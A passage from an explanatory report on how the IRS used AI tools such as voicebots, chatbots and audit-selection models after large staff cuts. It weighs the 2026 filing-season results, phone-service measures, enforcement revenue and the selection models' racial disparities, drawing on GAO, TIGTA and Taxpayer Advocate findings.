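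IT accounts for at least 16 of the 61 IRS entries in the Treasury's January inventory. One generative AI program processes IT help desk requests, and a code assistant helps developers write automated tests, according to FedScoop. Another tool creates artificial tax data that staff use to test their systems and simulate fraud. These tools may be more important than they seem, because the IRS's IT workforce had shrunk by 16% under the Trump administration.

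The published examples related to training involve teaching employees to use AI. The Treasury runs several programs that teach skills such as data literacy to existing staff, and an official told GAO that demand for AI training had grown along with interest in the tools.

Time saved by office software is hard to turn into a smaller payroll. If a tool saved each of 74,000 employees 10 minutes in an eight-hour day, it would save the equivalent of about 1,500 people's work. But no employee would become unnecessary, because each would still have 98% of their work to do. The agency would gain only if people used the spare minutes for something useful, which is plausible but hard to verify.

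The IRS canceled the contract for one of its translation tools without consulting the officials responsible for it. People who had used the tool told GAO that it had advantages over the remaining one, including the ability to improve its list of tax terms.

### The missing measurements

GAO found that the IRS had not set any measures of how much its AI helps the agency. Managers had to report some performance figures for each use case, but these described how well the model worked technically. A program can transcribe speech almost perfectly and still save no time if nobody needs the transcript. GAO said the agency could, for example, collect data on the staff time saved by replacing a manual process. It recommended that managers report on outcomes, and the IRS agreed.

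Federal rules require agencies to assess the real-world effects of AI only when it is "high-impact", meaning its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious consequences for people's rights or safety. A meeting summarizer or an IT chatbot would rarely qualify. This requirement makes sense as a protection for the public, but it leaves out many tools meant mainly to save labor.

Without such figures, even neutral accounts can describe only possible benefits. GAO's *Inside the IRS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a blog post for the general public, says that bots "could free up staff" for harder questions but doesn't estimate how many staff or hours. Clifford and Salesforce also described what their agents would do without quantifying the benefit.

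The IRS could get a usable estimate of the time its AI systems save at fairly low cost. Taxpayer 360 is due to reach some assistors before others, so the agency could compare how long the two groups take over similar accounts. It would have to count the time spent correcting mistakes and handling repeat calls, and choose the first group at random or at least avoid giving the system to its best assistors first. It could test the fraud pilot the same way, counting the time spent checking the agent's summaries.

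## How well did the smaller IRS serve taxpayers in 2026, and how much of that was AI's doing?

The IRS processed electronic returns and paid most refunds about as quickly in 2026 as in 2025, with over a quarter fewer employees. People who filed on paper, wanted a paper check or needed to talk to somebody usually waited longer. Most of the good results came from automation that the agency had built over many years. AI's clearest contribution was on the phones, and it was small. Automated systems answered about 300,000 more calls than the year before, while employees answered 2 million fewer.

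### Bisignano's scoreboard

Bisignano told the Senate Finance Committee on 15 April 2026, the last day of the filing season, that the IRS would open a leadership academy to teach managers "how you can have less people and better results." He offered the season's numbers as proof. In his written testimony, he said the IRS had received about 120 million individual returns by 10 April and issued about 80 million refunds worth $274 billion. He also reported that assistors had spent almost 50% less time idle than the year before and that callers waited less than 10 minutes on average. At the hearing, he added that online inquiries had risen by 60%, according to FedScoop's *IRS chief tells receptive Republicans, doubting Democrats* (2026).

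He also told the senators that 98 million refunds had gone out within 21 days. That number is too high, because by 17 April the IRS had issued only 90.4 million refunds on the year's returns, regardless of how long they took. His claim about speed was better supported. GAO's *2026 Filing Season* (2026) reports that the IRS issued nine out of 10 direct-deposit refunds in 21 days or less.

Bisignano credited "technology" with these results, so crediting AI specifically goes further than he did at the time. Two days earlier, he had told Fox Business that the place for AI and technology was "really around that, increasing the compliance."

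His broader claim has independent support. Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, reports to Congress without prior review by the IRS. In the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), she concluded that the IRS "performed better than expected in most respects," and that the most important reason was its continued progress in information technology. She also credited stable leadership in the unit that runs the filing season, which had kept its managers while the rest of the agency was losing them.

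The end-of-season figures from GAO and the Taxpayer Advocate Service show where the results held up and where they didn't:

| Measure | 2025 season | 2026 season |
|---|---|---|
| Individual returns processed | 138.1 million | 138.6 million |
| Refunds issued | 86.0 million | 90.4 million |
| Average time to issue a direct-deposit refund | 13 days | 13 days |
| Average time to issue a paper-check refund | 13 days | 36 days |
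| Average time to process an individual return filed on paper | 16 days | 30 days |
| Returns and cases needing manual work at season's end | 9.0 million | 10.5 million |
| Letters and other correspondence awaiting a reply | 7.6 million | 6.8 million |
| Calls answered by assistors on the main lines | 8.9 million | 6.9 million |
| Average wait on the main lines | 3 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Visits to local assistance centers | 745,000 | 626,000 |

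The first three rows describe work that computers usually do from start to finish. Nearly all individual returns arrive electronically, and most of those went through without an employee touching them. The IRS processed 98% of the individual and business returns it received. It processed the same share in 2024 and 2025, when it had far more employees, so this figure is a poor test of whether the agency has enough people.

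Most of the other rows cover services that involve people, and these got worse, except for correspondence. Paper checks were slower largely because of a policy choice. A March 2025 executive order told agencies to stop issuing them, so the IRS first wrote to taxpayers asking for bank details and generally sent a check only if they had not replied after about six weeks.

Even electronic filers could end up waiting for an employee. The IRS suspended more than 14 million individual returns during processing because of errors, mismatched data or suspected fraud. Most of these taxpayers did not wait much longer than usual, but about 1.1 million received their refunds after the normal processing time and waited an average of 5.5 weeks.

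### Paper returns and the missing programming

The IRS went into the season with a backlog. TIGTA (2026) warned that inventories in the agency's main return-processing programs were 129% above pre-pandemic levels in December 2025. TIGTA's *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026) used a narrower count, covering seven programs for individual returns, and found that the backlog grew from 1.9 million at the start of the season to 2.4 million at the end of February.

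Inventories normally rise at that time of year, so it is fairer to compare with the same week in 2025, when TIGTA's figures add up to about 2.2 million. The number of paper returns waiting has since risen from 330,000 to 630,000, which accounts for the whole increase. The other six programs together had about 7% less work outstanding than a year earlier.

IRS managers told TIGTA that the paper piled up because the programming needed to process it was not ready until mid-February. IRS officials told GAO that the system for individual paper returns could not handle the new tax year's forms for the first six weeks of 2026, and that the scanning system for business returns could not handle them at any point in the season. They blamed the loss of experienced staff who buy information technology, which had delayed requests for the necessary updates. Bisignano had told the Senate that the IRS cut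 $2 billion from its technology budget "without any operational disruptions." The savings came from contracts rather than the salaries of the staff who left, but a scanning system that was out of action for a whole filing season still looks like a disruption.

Contractors took over much of the work, using software that extracts data from scanned paper returns and sends it to the IRS in the same format as an electronic return. They started slowly, scanning only 4% of individual paper returns by early December 2025. In the 2026 season, by the Taxpayer Advocate Service's count, they digitized 785,000 individual returns, or 27.6% of those filed on paper, up from less than 1% in the 2025 season. They also digitized about 3.7 million returns on two common payroll-tax forms, nearly 94% of the total. Individual returns lagged because only one of the four contractors had passed the IRS's tests for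 scanning them.

Scanning left some manual work in place and may have only moved some of it to a later stage. The accuracy rate for scanned returns fell from 92% in 2024 to 87% in 2025 and 85% in 2026. IRS employees can also fix certain problems while processing a return by hand, but the contractors cannot, so someone else has to fix those problems later. The number of paper returns waiting to enter the system fell from 2.27 million to 2 million, but the number suspended later in processing rose from 3.4 million to 5.4 million. Suspected identity theft and mismatched names also cause suspensions, so scanning probably explains only part of the increase.

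It is unclear how much of the scanning counts as AI. GAO describes it only as software, and none of the IRS's own AI projects for extracting data from paper forms was operating in June 2025. Some of the labor also moved from the IRS's payroll to its contract budget, a cost that the falling headcount does not reflect.

Two other tools did save employees some work. FixERS follows the steps an employee would take to correct particular errors on a return. TIGTA found that by 27 February it had received about 212,000 returns and resolved 51% of the errors. It sent the rest to employees, often because it did not have access to the whole electronic return. A second program had handled 36,159 amended returns by 27 March, using 45 scenarios that the IRS had defined in advance. The Taxpayer Advocate Service uses a rate of 1.21 cases an hour for this sort of work. At that rate, employees would have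 needed about 30,000 hours to handle those returns, roughly a year's work for 14 people. Both tools seem to follow fixed rules rather than learn from data, which may be why they can finish a case without anyone checking it.

### How a call reaches a person

A caller to one of the IRS's main lines typically goes through these steps:

1. A recorded menu asks what the call is about. Some people hang up here, before they have joined a queue.
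2. On many lines, a voicebot asks the caller to say what they need and tries to deal with it.
3. If the voicebot cannot help, or the caller wants a person, the phone system puts the call in a queue for an assistor.
4. The caller waits. Some give up, and if waits exceed 15 minutes the IRS may offer to call back.
5. An assistor answers.

The IRS's traditional headline measure, the level of service, covers only the last three steps. In its basic form the calculation is:

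**Level of service = calls that reach an assistor ÷ calls that the phone system routes to assistors**

The level of service leaves out people who hang up before joining the queue and people whom the phone system sends to an automated answer, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026). Suppose that 100 people call, 40 give up at the menu or get a recorded answer, and 60 ask for an assistor, of whom 51 reach one. The level of service is 51 ÷ 60, or 85%, although only 51% of the callers spoke to a person.

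A voicebot can therefore raise the score without helping anyone. Suppose the IRS adds one to the same line, and 20 of the 60 people who wanted an assistor never join the queue. If assistors answer 36 of the remaining 40 calls, the level of service rises to 90% while the number of people who speak to an employee falls from 51 to 36. The score is 90% whether the voicebot solved those 20 people's problems or they hung up in frustration.

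### What Bisignano changed

On 26 January 2026, the day the filing season opened, the IRS replaced its "level of service" measure with the "Assistor Service Rate". The only difference is that the new measure also counts live chats, in which taxpayers exchange typed messages with an employee. The main lines had about 12,000 live chats and 6.9 million answered calls, so the two measures are comparable in practice.

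The change of target had a larger effect. The IRS aimed for 85% in 2025 and reached 87%. For 2026 it lowered the target to 70% and reached 73%. One of Bisignano's 11 priorities for the year was to exceed all of the agency's public performance metrics, and the lower target let the IRS do so on this one even though its result fell 14 points.

The lower goal had a good reason behind it. The same employees answer phones and letters and cannot easily switch between the two, so meeting a high phone target means keeping some of them free for the next call. In the 2023 season, assistors spent nearly 1.3 million hours waiting for calls, as much as 34% of their time in the most heavily staffed periods. The Taxpayer Advocate had recommended accepting somewhat worse phone service to get through more letters. Bisignano's reduction in idle time came from that tradeoff, which also made callers wait longer.

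The IRS also planned to introduce a "Customer Response Rate" by 1 October 2026, according to its reply to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*. The rate would be the number of calls and live chats that employees answer plus the paper cases they close, divided by all the calls, chats and cases received. Combining them would discourage managers from neglecting letters to improve the phone score, but it could also hide poor phone service. If employees answered seven of 10 calls and closed all of five paper cases, the rate would be 80%. The Taxpayer Advocate Service called the idea promising, but wanted the rate to measure whether the taxpayer's problem was solved.

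### Four answers to one question

The phone results for 2026 look very different depending on which calls they include. All four of these figures describe the main lines, about 30 of the IRS's roughly 100, which the Accounts Management unit runs:

| Measure | What counts as success | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistor Service Rate | Reaching an assistor by phone or chat | Calls and chats routed to assistors | 73% |
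| Share answered, without voicebot calls | Reaching an assistor | Calls received outside the voicebots | 59% |
| TIGTA's Level of Access, to 28 February | An answer from an assistor or an automated system | All attempts to call during open hours | 44% |
| Share answered, with voicebot calls | Reaching an assistor | All calls received | 21% |

The 73% overstates a caller's chances because it excludes everyone who dropped out early. Some callers only wanted to know where their refund was, and a voicebot could tell them, so the 21% is too low. TIGTA's 44% is a reasonable compromise, though it counts any automated answer as a success. It is also hard to compare with the 30% TIGTA calculated a year earlier, because that figure left out services on the IRS's new voicebot platform.

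Service on most of the other lines was worse. Excluding voicebots, these lines took 43% of all calls to the IRS, and assistors answered only 34% of them, after an average wait of 27 minutes, the Taxpayer Advocate Service found. The busiest line, for people who need to pay their tax bill in installments, received 3.4 million calls. Assistors answered 31% of them, after an average wait of 45 minutes. The gap between these lines and the main ones predates the cuts. Waits on 27 lines outside the headline measure averaged 17 to 19 minutes in the 2024 season, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Didn’t Accurately Report Wait Times for Taxpayers Calling for Help*. But the average wait across all lines rose from 8 minutes in 2025 to 14 in 2026.

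Automation caused some of the demand for these lines. The IRS's identity-theft filters selected about 2.6 million returns for review by 18 April, up from 2.3 million the year before. Many of these taxpayers then had to prove who they were online, in person or by phone. The phone line for identity checks received 2.4 million calls, and 19% reached an assistor. By 18 April the IRS had confirmed identity theft on only 59,000 of the returns and released refunds on about 1.2 million. It cleared 269,000 returns using only its own records, up from 24,000 in 2025. Better screening like this may well save more staff time than a better voicebot, because the taxpayer has no reason to call.

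### Answered calls and solved problems

None of these measures shows whether a caller got the right answer. IRS employees answered more than 28 million calls in fiscal 2025, according to TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026). TIGTA's auditors listened to recordings of 200 calls from February to May 2025 and judged that 52 callers (26%) had received poor service, according to Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*. TIGTA estimated the rate at 34% on the main lines and 18% on the compliance lines. Nearly half of the failures were dropped or disconnected calls, and long holds were the next most common problem, according to National Taxpayers Union's *New Report on Poor IRS Service*.

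Those calls were made before most of the 2025 departures took effect, so they are a baseline for judging the smaller IRS. TIGTA does not appear to have published a comparable sample from 2026, but the evidence on training is discouraging. IRS officials told GAO that of the 2,239 people hired for the main phone lines and related correspondence by late March, only 524 had completed full training in both by mid-February, when the peak began. Tina Collins, of the National Association of Enrolled Agents, which represents tax practitioners, told Bloomberg Government that phone staff were "just not as well-versed" as before. That is one practitioner's impression, but it is what one would expect after the IRS lost experienced staff and shortened training.

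### How the bots work

IRS bots differ in whether they give scripted answers or generate them, and in whether they can see the caller's account. A bot without account access can only give general information, such as how to make a payment. A bot must verify the caller's identity before discussing a particular tax bill, because the law forbids the IRS to disclose tax information to the wrong person.

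The Automated Collection System, the unit that handles unpaid taxes and missing returns, was the first part of the IRS to try chat. In 2017 it let taxpayers chat live with employees about general questions, and from 2019 verified taxpayers could discuss their own accounts. In December 2021 it added a chatbot with preprogrammed replies in English and Spanish. It added a general voicebot in January 2022 and a second one in June that let verified callers set up installment plans and make payments.

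A scripted bot is well suited to setting up installment plans because the request is specific, the rules are known, and it is easy to check whether the plan was set up. A caller who disputes a bill or doesn't understand a notice needs someone to find out what went wrong, and a fixed set of replies will rarely cover that.

IRS officials told TIGTA that the collection chatbot does not use generative AI. It matches the taxpayer's choices to a list of established topics. Voicebots also have to recognize speech, which is usually a machine-learning task, so a voicebot can count as AI even when people wrote every answer it gives.

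Voicebots received 27.6 million calls across all IRS lines in the 2026 season, 4% more than in 2025. The Taxpayer Advocate Service found that they completed only 17% of these calls, and that most of the other callers either transferred to an assistor or disconnected. That is about 4.7 million completed calls, close to GAO's count of 4.8 million calls answered by automation, nearly all of them by voicebots. A completed call may not have resolved the caller's problem, because a caller can reach the end of a script and still need to call again.

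### TIGTA's test of the collection chat

The most detailed independent test of the IRS's chat services is TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), published on 15 June. It covers the collection unit's chatbot and live chat but not its voicebots. The auditors tried the chatbot in March 2025, examined performance reports from February 2023 to December 2024, and read transcripts of chats handled by 40 employees.

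The auditors followed 206 paths through the chatbot's menus, from the opening prompt to the closing survey. The answers needed improvement on 29 paths, or 14%. Some contained a broken link, and one gave the taxpayer a form to download without explaining how to fill it in. The auditors also typed 53 keywords into the search box, and the chatbot failed to recognize or properly answer 44 of them, or 83%. It did not recognize "Debit Card", for instance, and offered the opening menu again. Some searches returned computer code. The Spanish version had no search box.

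The difference between 14% and 83% is what one would expect from a scripted chatbot. It worked tolerably when people followed its script and usually failed when they used their own words. TIGTA warned that poor information could lead taxpayers to file an inaccurate return or contact the IRS again. A scripted error is at least the same for everyone, unlike a generative bot's, so the IRS can find it once and correct it.

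Taxpayers could also go from the chatbot to a live chat with an employee. The reports for 2023 and 2024 recorded 635,684 chats, and TIGTA classed 54% of them as unresolved. The unresolved chats include 136,838 in which the taxpayer left before an employee joined. A fairer measure of the employees' work excludes these, which lowers the unresolved share to about 42%. But "resolved" was a generous category that included taxpayers the employee had referred to another part of the IRS.

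These shares are approximate because the underlying data was poor. The reports contained 22,628 more resolution codes than chats, since some employees entered several codes for one chat and others entered none. One employee appeared to be handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed only three. The likely cause was a faulty calculation of chat length, which the IRS and its vendor were still investigating in December 2025.

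However, TIGTA confirmed that 24 of the 40 employees it examined were handling several chats at a time, and 12 of them had at least one chat open with a verified taxpayer while they worked on another. An employee doing this could send one person's tax details to someone else. The IRS said it had limited employees to one chat at a time from April 2025.

TIGTA also found that the collection unit had no performance measures for its chat services and had never assessed their effect on phone calls. But officials had written in an internal document that the chatbot was reducing demand for the phone lines, and in June 2025 the IRS made live chat permanent. The chatbot ended its sessions by asking taxpayers whether the information had been helpful and thanking them for feedback that would improve the service. Officials admitted to the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers.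 When the Taxpayer Advocate Service asked for a better measure of bots, the IRS replied that it already gathered survey data from its chatbots and voicebots, though it may have been referring to bots in other divisions.

The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations. It said it had fixed the broken links and poor answers, started formally reviewing employees' chats, and written guidance for their managers. It also asked its vendor to add a Spanish search box. It was less definite about performance measures, promising to evaluate the available data and then make recommendations. A move to generative AI did not look imminent during the audit, because officials said the agency's AI strategy was on hold indefinitely while they waited for one from the Treasury.

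### How much credit AI deserves

Electronic filing was the main reason the IRS processed returns and paid refunds quickly. The share of individual returns filed electronically was already 93.6% in 2021, and it rose from 96.9% in 2025 to 97.6% in 2026. AI helped screen these returns for fraud, but it had done so in earlier years too, so it does not explain how the IRS coped with fewer people.

The improvement in correspondence probably came from scheduling. Idle time for 2025 is not public, but the phone target was the same as in 2023. If assistors were idle for about 1.3 million hours again, halving that would free 650,000 hours, enough to close nearly 800,000 cases at 1.21 an hour. The correspondence backlog fell by 800,000. The close match is partly luck, since the IRS also received about 600,000 more pieces of correspondence than in 2025. Still, a different schedule could account for a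 change of this size without AI.

New hires also helped, though there were fewer than planned. The specialists reassigned from other divisions did not help during the season because they were still in training. IRS officials told GAO that none of them worked on correspondence before the season ended.

GAO counted 3.1 million fewer calls to the main lines, and IRS officials thought better online tools might be one reason. Taxpayers checked "Where's My Refund?" 346 million times, 9% more than in 2025, and there were 64.4 million online accounts by the end of February, up 25% in a year. A refund tracker looks up and displays a record, which does not require AI. The agency's new mobile app came too late to affect the season. *IRS Bets on New App to Do More With Thousands Fewer Employees* (Smith, 2026), published by the conservative news site RedState, reported its launch on 29 September. The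 app will have to attract people who did not use the old one, IRS2Go, whose active users had fallen from 4.8 million to 4.1 million by February.

Voicebots are the AI tool most likely to have replaced some employees' work. GAO found that automation handled 41% of the calls answered on the main lines, up from 34% in 2025. Most of that increase came from employees answering fewer calls, down from 8.9 million to 6.9 million. Calls answered by automation rose only from 4.5 million to 4.8 million. Even if automation had answered no more calls than in 2025, the drop in calls answered by employees would have raised its share to about 39%.

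On these figures, the growth in automated answers made up for at most 15% of the fall in calls answered by people. Even that assumes every extra automated call solved the caller's problem and would otherwise have gone to a person.

AI may also have helped the assistors. In mid-February the IRS released the first part of Taxpayer 360, an AI research tool that finds and explains passages in the agency's manual. TIGTA reported that more than 9,000 people had access by 7 March, compared with the IRS's goal of 5,000 by September. The rest of the system, including tools for managing calls and recording notes, was due to reach only small groups during 2026. The research tool might help a new assistor with little training a lot, but using it was optional.

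The available data does not allow a precise estimate of AI's overall share of the season's results. New AI probably contributed close to nothing to returns and refunds. For phone service, the 300,000 additional automated answers amount to about 3% of all calls answered on the main lines.

The agency could find out much more from records it already keeps. After a voicebot verifies a caller's identity, the IRS can check whether that person calls or writes about the same problem within the next month, and whether a promised payment plan was set up. It could also let a random sample of callers skip the voicebot and go straight to the queue, to measure how much of the assistors' time the voicebot saves.

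## Can AI make up for the auditors who left?

The results so far suggest that AI can't make up for the auditors who left. The IRS lost about a third of its revenue agents in a year, and its audit AI mostly helps choose which returns to examine, a step before the audit itself. Better choices could recover part of the loss. However, AI helped pick 82 very large partnerships to audit, and 33 of the first 36 audits to finish resulted in no changes. Enforcement revenue has held up better than the number of audits, mainly because most of it comes from collecting tax that the IRS already knows people owe.

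### The case for better selection

In May 2025, Democrats in Congress argued that the cuts would hurt tax collection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that training people for high-end audits takes years, and that the IRS could use "this AI boom" to "enhance collections", according to The Star's *Bessent says $2 billion cut from IRS technology budget without disruptions* (2025). In October, Treasury leaders still expected AI to help offset the staff losses, according to *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Internal Revenue Service* (Hill, 2025).

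Bisignano put "data-driven enforcement" first among three priorities in his introduction to the fiscal 2027 budget request. He wrote that AI would direct staff to higher-value cases and reduce the burden on taxpayers who comply. The IRS plans to spend $79 million that year on case selection and anomaly detection, not counting labor.

The argument for using AI this way is a good one. A model can score every return soon after it arrives, whereas a new revenue agent needs years of training. AI could also reduce the large amount of work wasted on audits that find nothing to correct. Among partnership returns, the share of audits that ended with no change rose from 44% for tax year 2014 to 47% for tax year 2021, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026). These rates may fall as slower cases finish, because no-change audits tend to close first. Even so, if the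 IRS had spent all of that audit time on returns like the 53% that were changed, the same examiners could have corrected nearly twice as many.

The models are also cheap. Contracts for those described in TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) cost at least $16.5 million, and the IRS estimated that one model alone would add about $26 million a year in tax assessments.

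### How many auditors left, and how far audits fell

Most of the revenue agents who left did so early in the cuts. TIGTA's first count, reported in Indianapolis Business Journal's *IRS lost 31% of tax auditors in DOGE downsizing, watchdog finds*, showed that the IRS had lost more than 3,600 revenue agents, or 31% of the total, by March 2025. By January 2026 the loss had reached 3,864, or 33%, according to Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*. By March 2025 the IRS had also lost 18% of its revenue officers, who collect unpaid tax in person. Their number fell from 3,418 to 2,544 over fiscal 2025, a drop of just over a quarter.

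TIGTA published three years of enforcement figures in August 2026. The table uses the detailed account in Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026).

| Measure | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination and collection staff at year-end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Audits started, individuals with income over $400,000 | 35,000 | 58,000 | 43,000 |
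| Audits started, partnerships | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |
| Extra tax proposed after audits | $31.9 billion | $29.0 billion | $26.8 billion |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Revenue from collecting unpaid tax | $69.8 billion | $82.1 billion | $81.8 billion |
| All enforcement revenue | $86.1 billion | $98.7 billion | $93.8 billion |

By 10 January 2026 examination and collection staff had fallen further, to 17,517, which was 36% below the 2024 peak.

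Estimates of how far audits of individuals fell in fiscal 2025 range from 21% to 39%. TIGTA says that the IRS started 30% fewer. Counts in Taxgirl fell from about 387,000 to 307,000, or 21%. According to Money, the Taxpayer Advocate Service counted 335,000 audits in 2024 and 205,000 in 2025, a fall of 39%. These figures probably cover different groups of audits.

Some of the drop came from a management decision. The Small Business/Self-Employed Division, which usually brings in the most enforcement revenue, paused new audits from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended in September, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). Officials told TIGTA they did not know what resources they would have. Audit starts could therefore recover somewhat without new staff or AI.

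Partnership audits had already fallen two-thirds in fiscal 2024, when the IRS was hiring. TIGTA blamed a reorganization, staff moves and training delays. This supports Bessent's point that new auditors take a long time to become useful. But audits of corporations with at least $250 million in assets rose 17% in fiscal 2025, and the IRS expected more growth as newly trained employees reached full productivity.

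The IRS does not appear to have published full audit counts for fiscal 2026, but in the budget request where it promises data-driven enforcement, it also plans far fewer audits of the highest earners than in 2025. It planned to start 2,264 audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more, down 39% from the 3,692 it started in 2025, and only 2,486 in fiscal 2027. It planned to raise partnership audits to 2,932 and then let them fall to 2,248.

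Bessent defended that request before a Senate subcommittee on 22 April 2026, calling the proposed $1.4 billion cut to the IRS "a modest decrease", according to Leddy's *Bessent Defends Proposed $1.4B IRS Budget Cut*. The request would cut the annual appropriation for enforcement by 18%, to $4.1 billion. Total enforcement funding, which includes user fees and other money, would fall by about 5%.

### Why revenue held up better than audits

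Collection brought in 87% of enforcement revenue in fiscal 2025. This work starts after the IRS has established what someone owes, and much of it is sending letters. The agency paused several kinds of automated collection notice during and after the pandemic. It restarted them in February 2024, and revenue from automated notices rose by nearly 12% that fiscal year.

The Automated Collection System unit collected $14.1 billion in fiscal 2025, up from $12.7 billion the year before, while its staff fell from 4,828 to 2,857. That is 88% more per employee based on year-end headcounts, but many of the people who left during fiscal 2025 had worked for part of it. Dividing by the average of the two headcounts reduces the rise to about 40%. TIGTA also credited the restarted notices and warned against treating the increase as a simple gain in productivity.

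Enforcement revenue fell by 5%, or almost $5 billion, in fiscal 2025, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, which drew on data that Reuters obtained. Revenue from audits fell by 35%. Total enforcement revenue can stay fairly steady while audits shrink because so much of it comes from collection.

Notices do little about income that taxpayers never report. The IRS projects that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion on time for tax year 2022. About $539 billion of this was tax that filers understated on their returns, and only $94 billion was tax they reported but didn't pay. The IRS can find some underreporting by using computers to compare returns with forms from employers and banks, but much of the rest takes an audit to find.

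### How the IRS picks a return to audit

The traditional method for individual returns has five steps:

1. Examiners thoroughly audit a random sample of returns, including many that look perfectly ordinary. The IRS calls this the National Research Program.
2. Analysts use the results to fit a statistical model. The main one, the Discriminant Index Function (DIF), dates from 1969 and estimates which combinations of entries tend to go with errors.
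3. The model gives each new return a score. A higher score means that an audit is more likely to be worthwhile.
4. The IRS takes returns from the top of the list and classifies them, which means deciding which entries to check and what type of employee should do it.
5. An examiner carries out the audit, and can drop the suggested issues or add others.

The random sample matters because a model trained only on returns that already looked suspicious would learn little about the ones nobody had checked. It could miss a new kind of evasion for years.

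AI now does most of the fourth step for returns that DIF selects. A classification model estimates each line of a return from the other lines and compares the estimate with what the taxpayer reported. It then sends the examiner the three most suspicious issues. If a taxpayer reports modest sales and very high travel costs, for instance, travel is likely to be one of the three.

Before adopting this model, the IRS compared it with manual classification in a controlled pilot. Employees classifying the same returns by hand had often reached different results. Automating the step let the agency move 14 classifiers to audit work, which is the basis for the estimate of $26 million a year. This is one of the few cases in which the IRS has quantified the labor saved by AI. By comparison, the agency lost about 3,900 revenue agents.

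Even a much better DIF score would affect only some audits. The IRS used DIF to select about 29% of the field audits that its Small Business/Self-Employed Division closed in fiscal 2023, though the share varies widely from year to year. The agency has more than 100 systems and 700 methods for finding its most valuable cases, according to a document that Money describes.

Unlike DIF, the newer models are also "unsupervised", meaning that they look for patterns in current returns without using data on which past returns turned out to be wrong. This lets them respond quickly to new behavior. But an unusual return may be correct, and these models can flag a family with huge medical bills whether the bills are real or invented.

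### The chance of an error and its size

A model can rank returns by how likely they are to contain an error or by how much tax the error is likely to involve. The two rankings can put very different people at the top. The figures in this example are invented, except for the 250 hours that the IRS says an audit of a very high earner can take.

| | Low-income return, audited by mail | Very high earner, audited in person |
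|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 90% | 40% |
| Extra tax if there is an error | $800 | $500,000 |
| Average extra tax per audit | $720 | $200,000 |
| Examiner's time | 2 hours | 250 hours |
| Average extra tax per hour | $360 | $800 |

A model that predicts the chance of an error would select the low-income return, since only 10% of such audits would end with no change. One that predicts the amount would select the high earner's return, even though 60% of those audits would find nothing. The ranking by tax per hour depends on the exact figures, and the low-income return would rank slightly higher if the high earner's error were worth $200,000.

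The IRS met this tradeoff when it piloted a new model for selecting individual returns to audit. It found that the model would raise more tax per hour of audit work but also produce more no-change audits, TIGTA reported. When TIGTA finished its review in 2025, managers had not decided whether to use the model. The pilot suggests that the IRS may sometimes have to choose between the higher-value cases Bisignano promised and his promise of less trouble for honest taxpayers.

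### Why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often

The choice of what to predict can also affect racial groups differently. In 2023, a Stanford-led team that included Treasury economists estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighborhoods. Most of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a credit for low-paid workers. Differences in how much tax these claimants underreported did not explain it.

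The team traced much of the disparity to the selection rule. In its simulations, choosing returns to keep the no-change rate low increased the audit rate for Black taxpayers, as did looking for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. Choosing returns with the largest total underpayment did not. A race-blind model can therefore produce a large racial disparity because of what its designers built it to find.

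The IRS had reason to look at these credits. TIGTA says the agency estimated $28.1 billion in improper payments across four refundable credits in fiscal 2025, more than a quarter of what it paid out on them. But each claim is small, and the IRS's own records lack much of the evidence it needs, such as where a child lived. According to a GAO report that FedScoop covered, IRS research identified outdated models and limited data on residency and family relationships as possible causes of the disparity.

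After the Stanford-led study, the IRS acknowledged the problem and said it would substantially reduce mail audits of people claiming the credit and test changes to its selection methods. The staff cuts may work against this, because mail audits need less skilled labor and an agency short of revenue agents has a reason to do more of them. The tax the IRS proposed after mail audits rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion in fiscal 2025, while the amount from field audits fell. The published totals do not show whether the racial disparity has changed.

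### The missing audit results

In a 2025 review, TIGTA tried to determine whether the models choose better returns to audit than the methods they replaced, but could not, because the IRS had no adequate process for comparing the two once the models were in use. The agency had tested some models before using them but had not established how well they continued to perform.

The IRS also did not always use the results of finished audits to improve its models, partly because of timing. For tax year 2021, it last ran the classification model in February 2023, about four months after the first audits of those returns began. Audits of businesses by the Large Business and International Division took more than a year on average. Results from one year could still improve the model for a later one. If examiners repeatedly checked an issue the model had suggested and found nothing, analysts could reduce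 that issue's weight. They could also look at profitable issues that the model had missed and examiners had added themselves.

Data was even scarcer for corporations. In March 2021 the IRS began using a model called the Line Anomaly Recommender to select returns from corporations with $10 million to $250 million in assets for new examiners to practice on. In fiscal 2015 to 2018, nearly half of the audits selected with an older model had ended with no change to the return. That is a low standard, but the division had no specific results to show whether the new model did better.

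TIGTA recommended that the IRS feed audit results back into the models, set performance measures for them, and combine several models where this improved accuracy. The IRS agreed, but said that the first two changes depended on staffing and new Treasury guidance, and that it already combined models where appropriate. TIGTA still listed the recommendations as open in January 2026.

Staff cuts could also weaken the AI models. IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits would mean less data on outcomes, so the agency might not be able to train new models reliably or update old ones when tax law changed. The IRS also had not finished documenting the AI models it was piloting to choose the sample for its research audits, according to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*. Those gaps matter more when the people who built the models may leave.

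### The 82 partnerships

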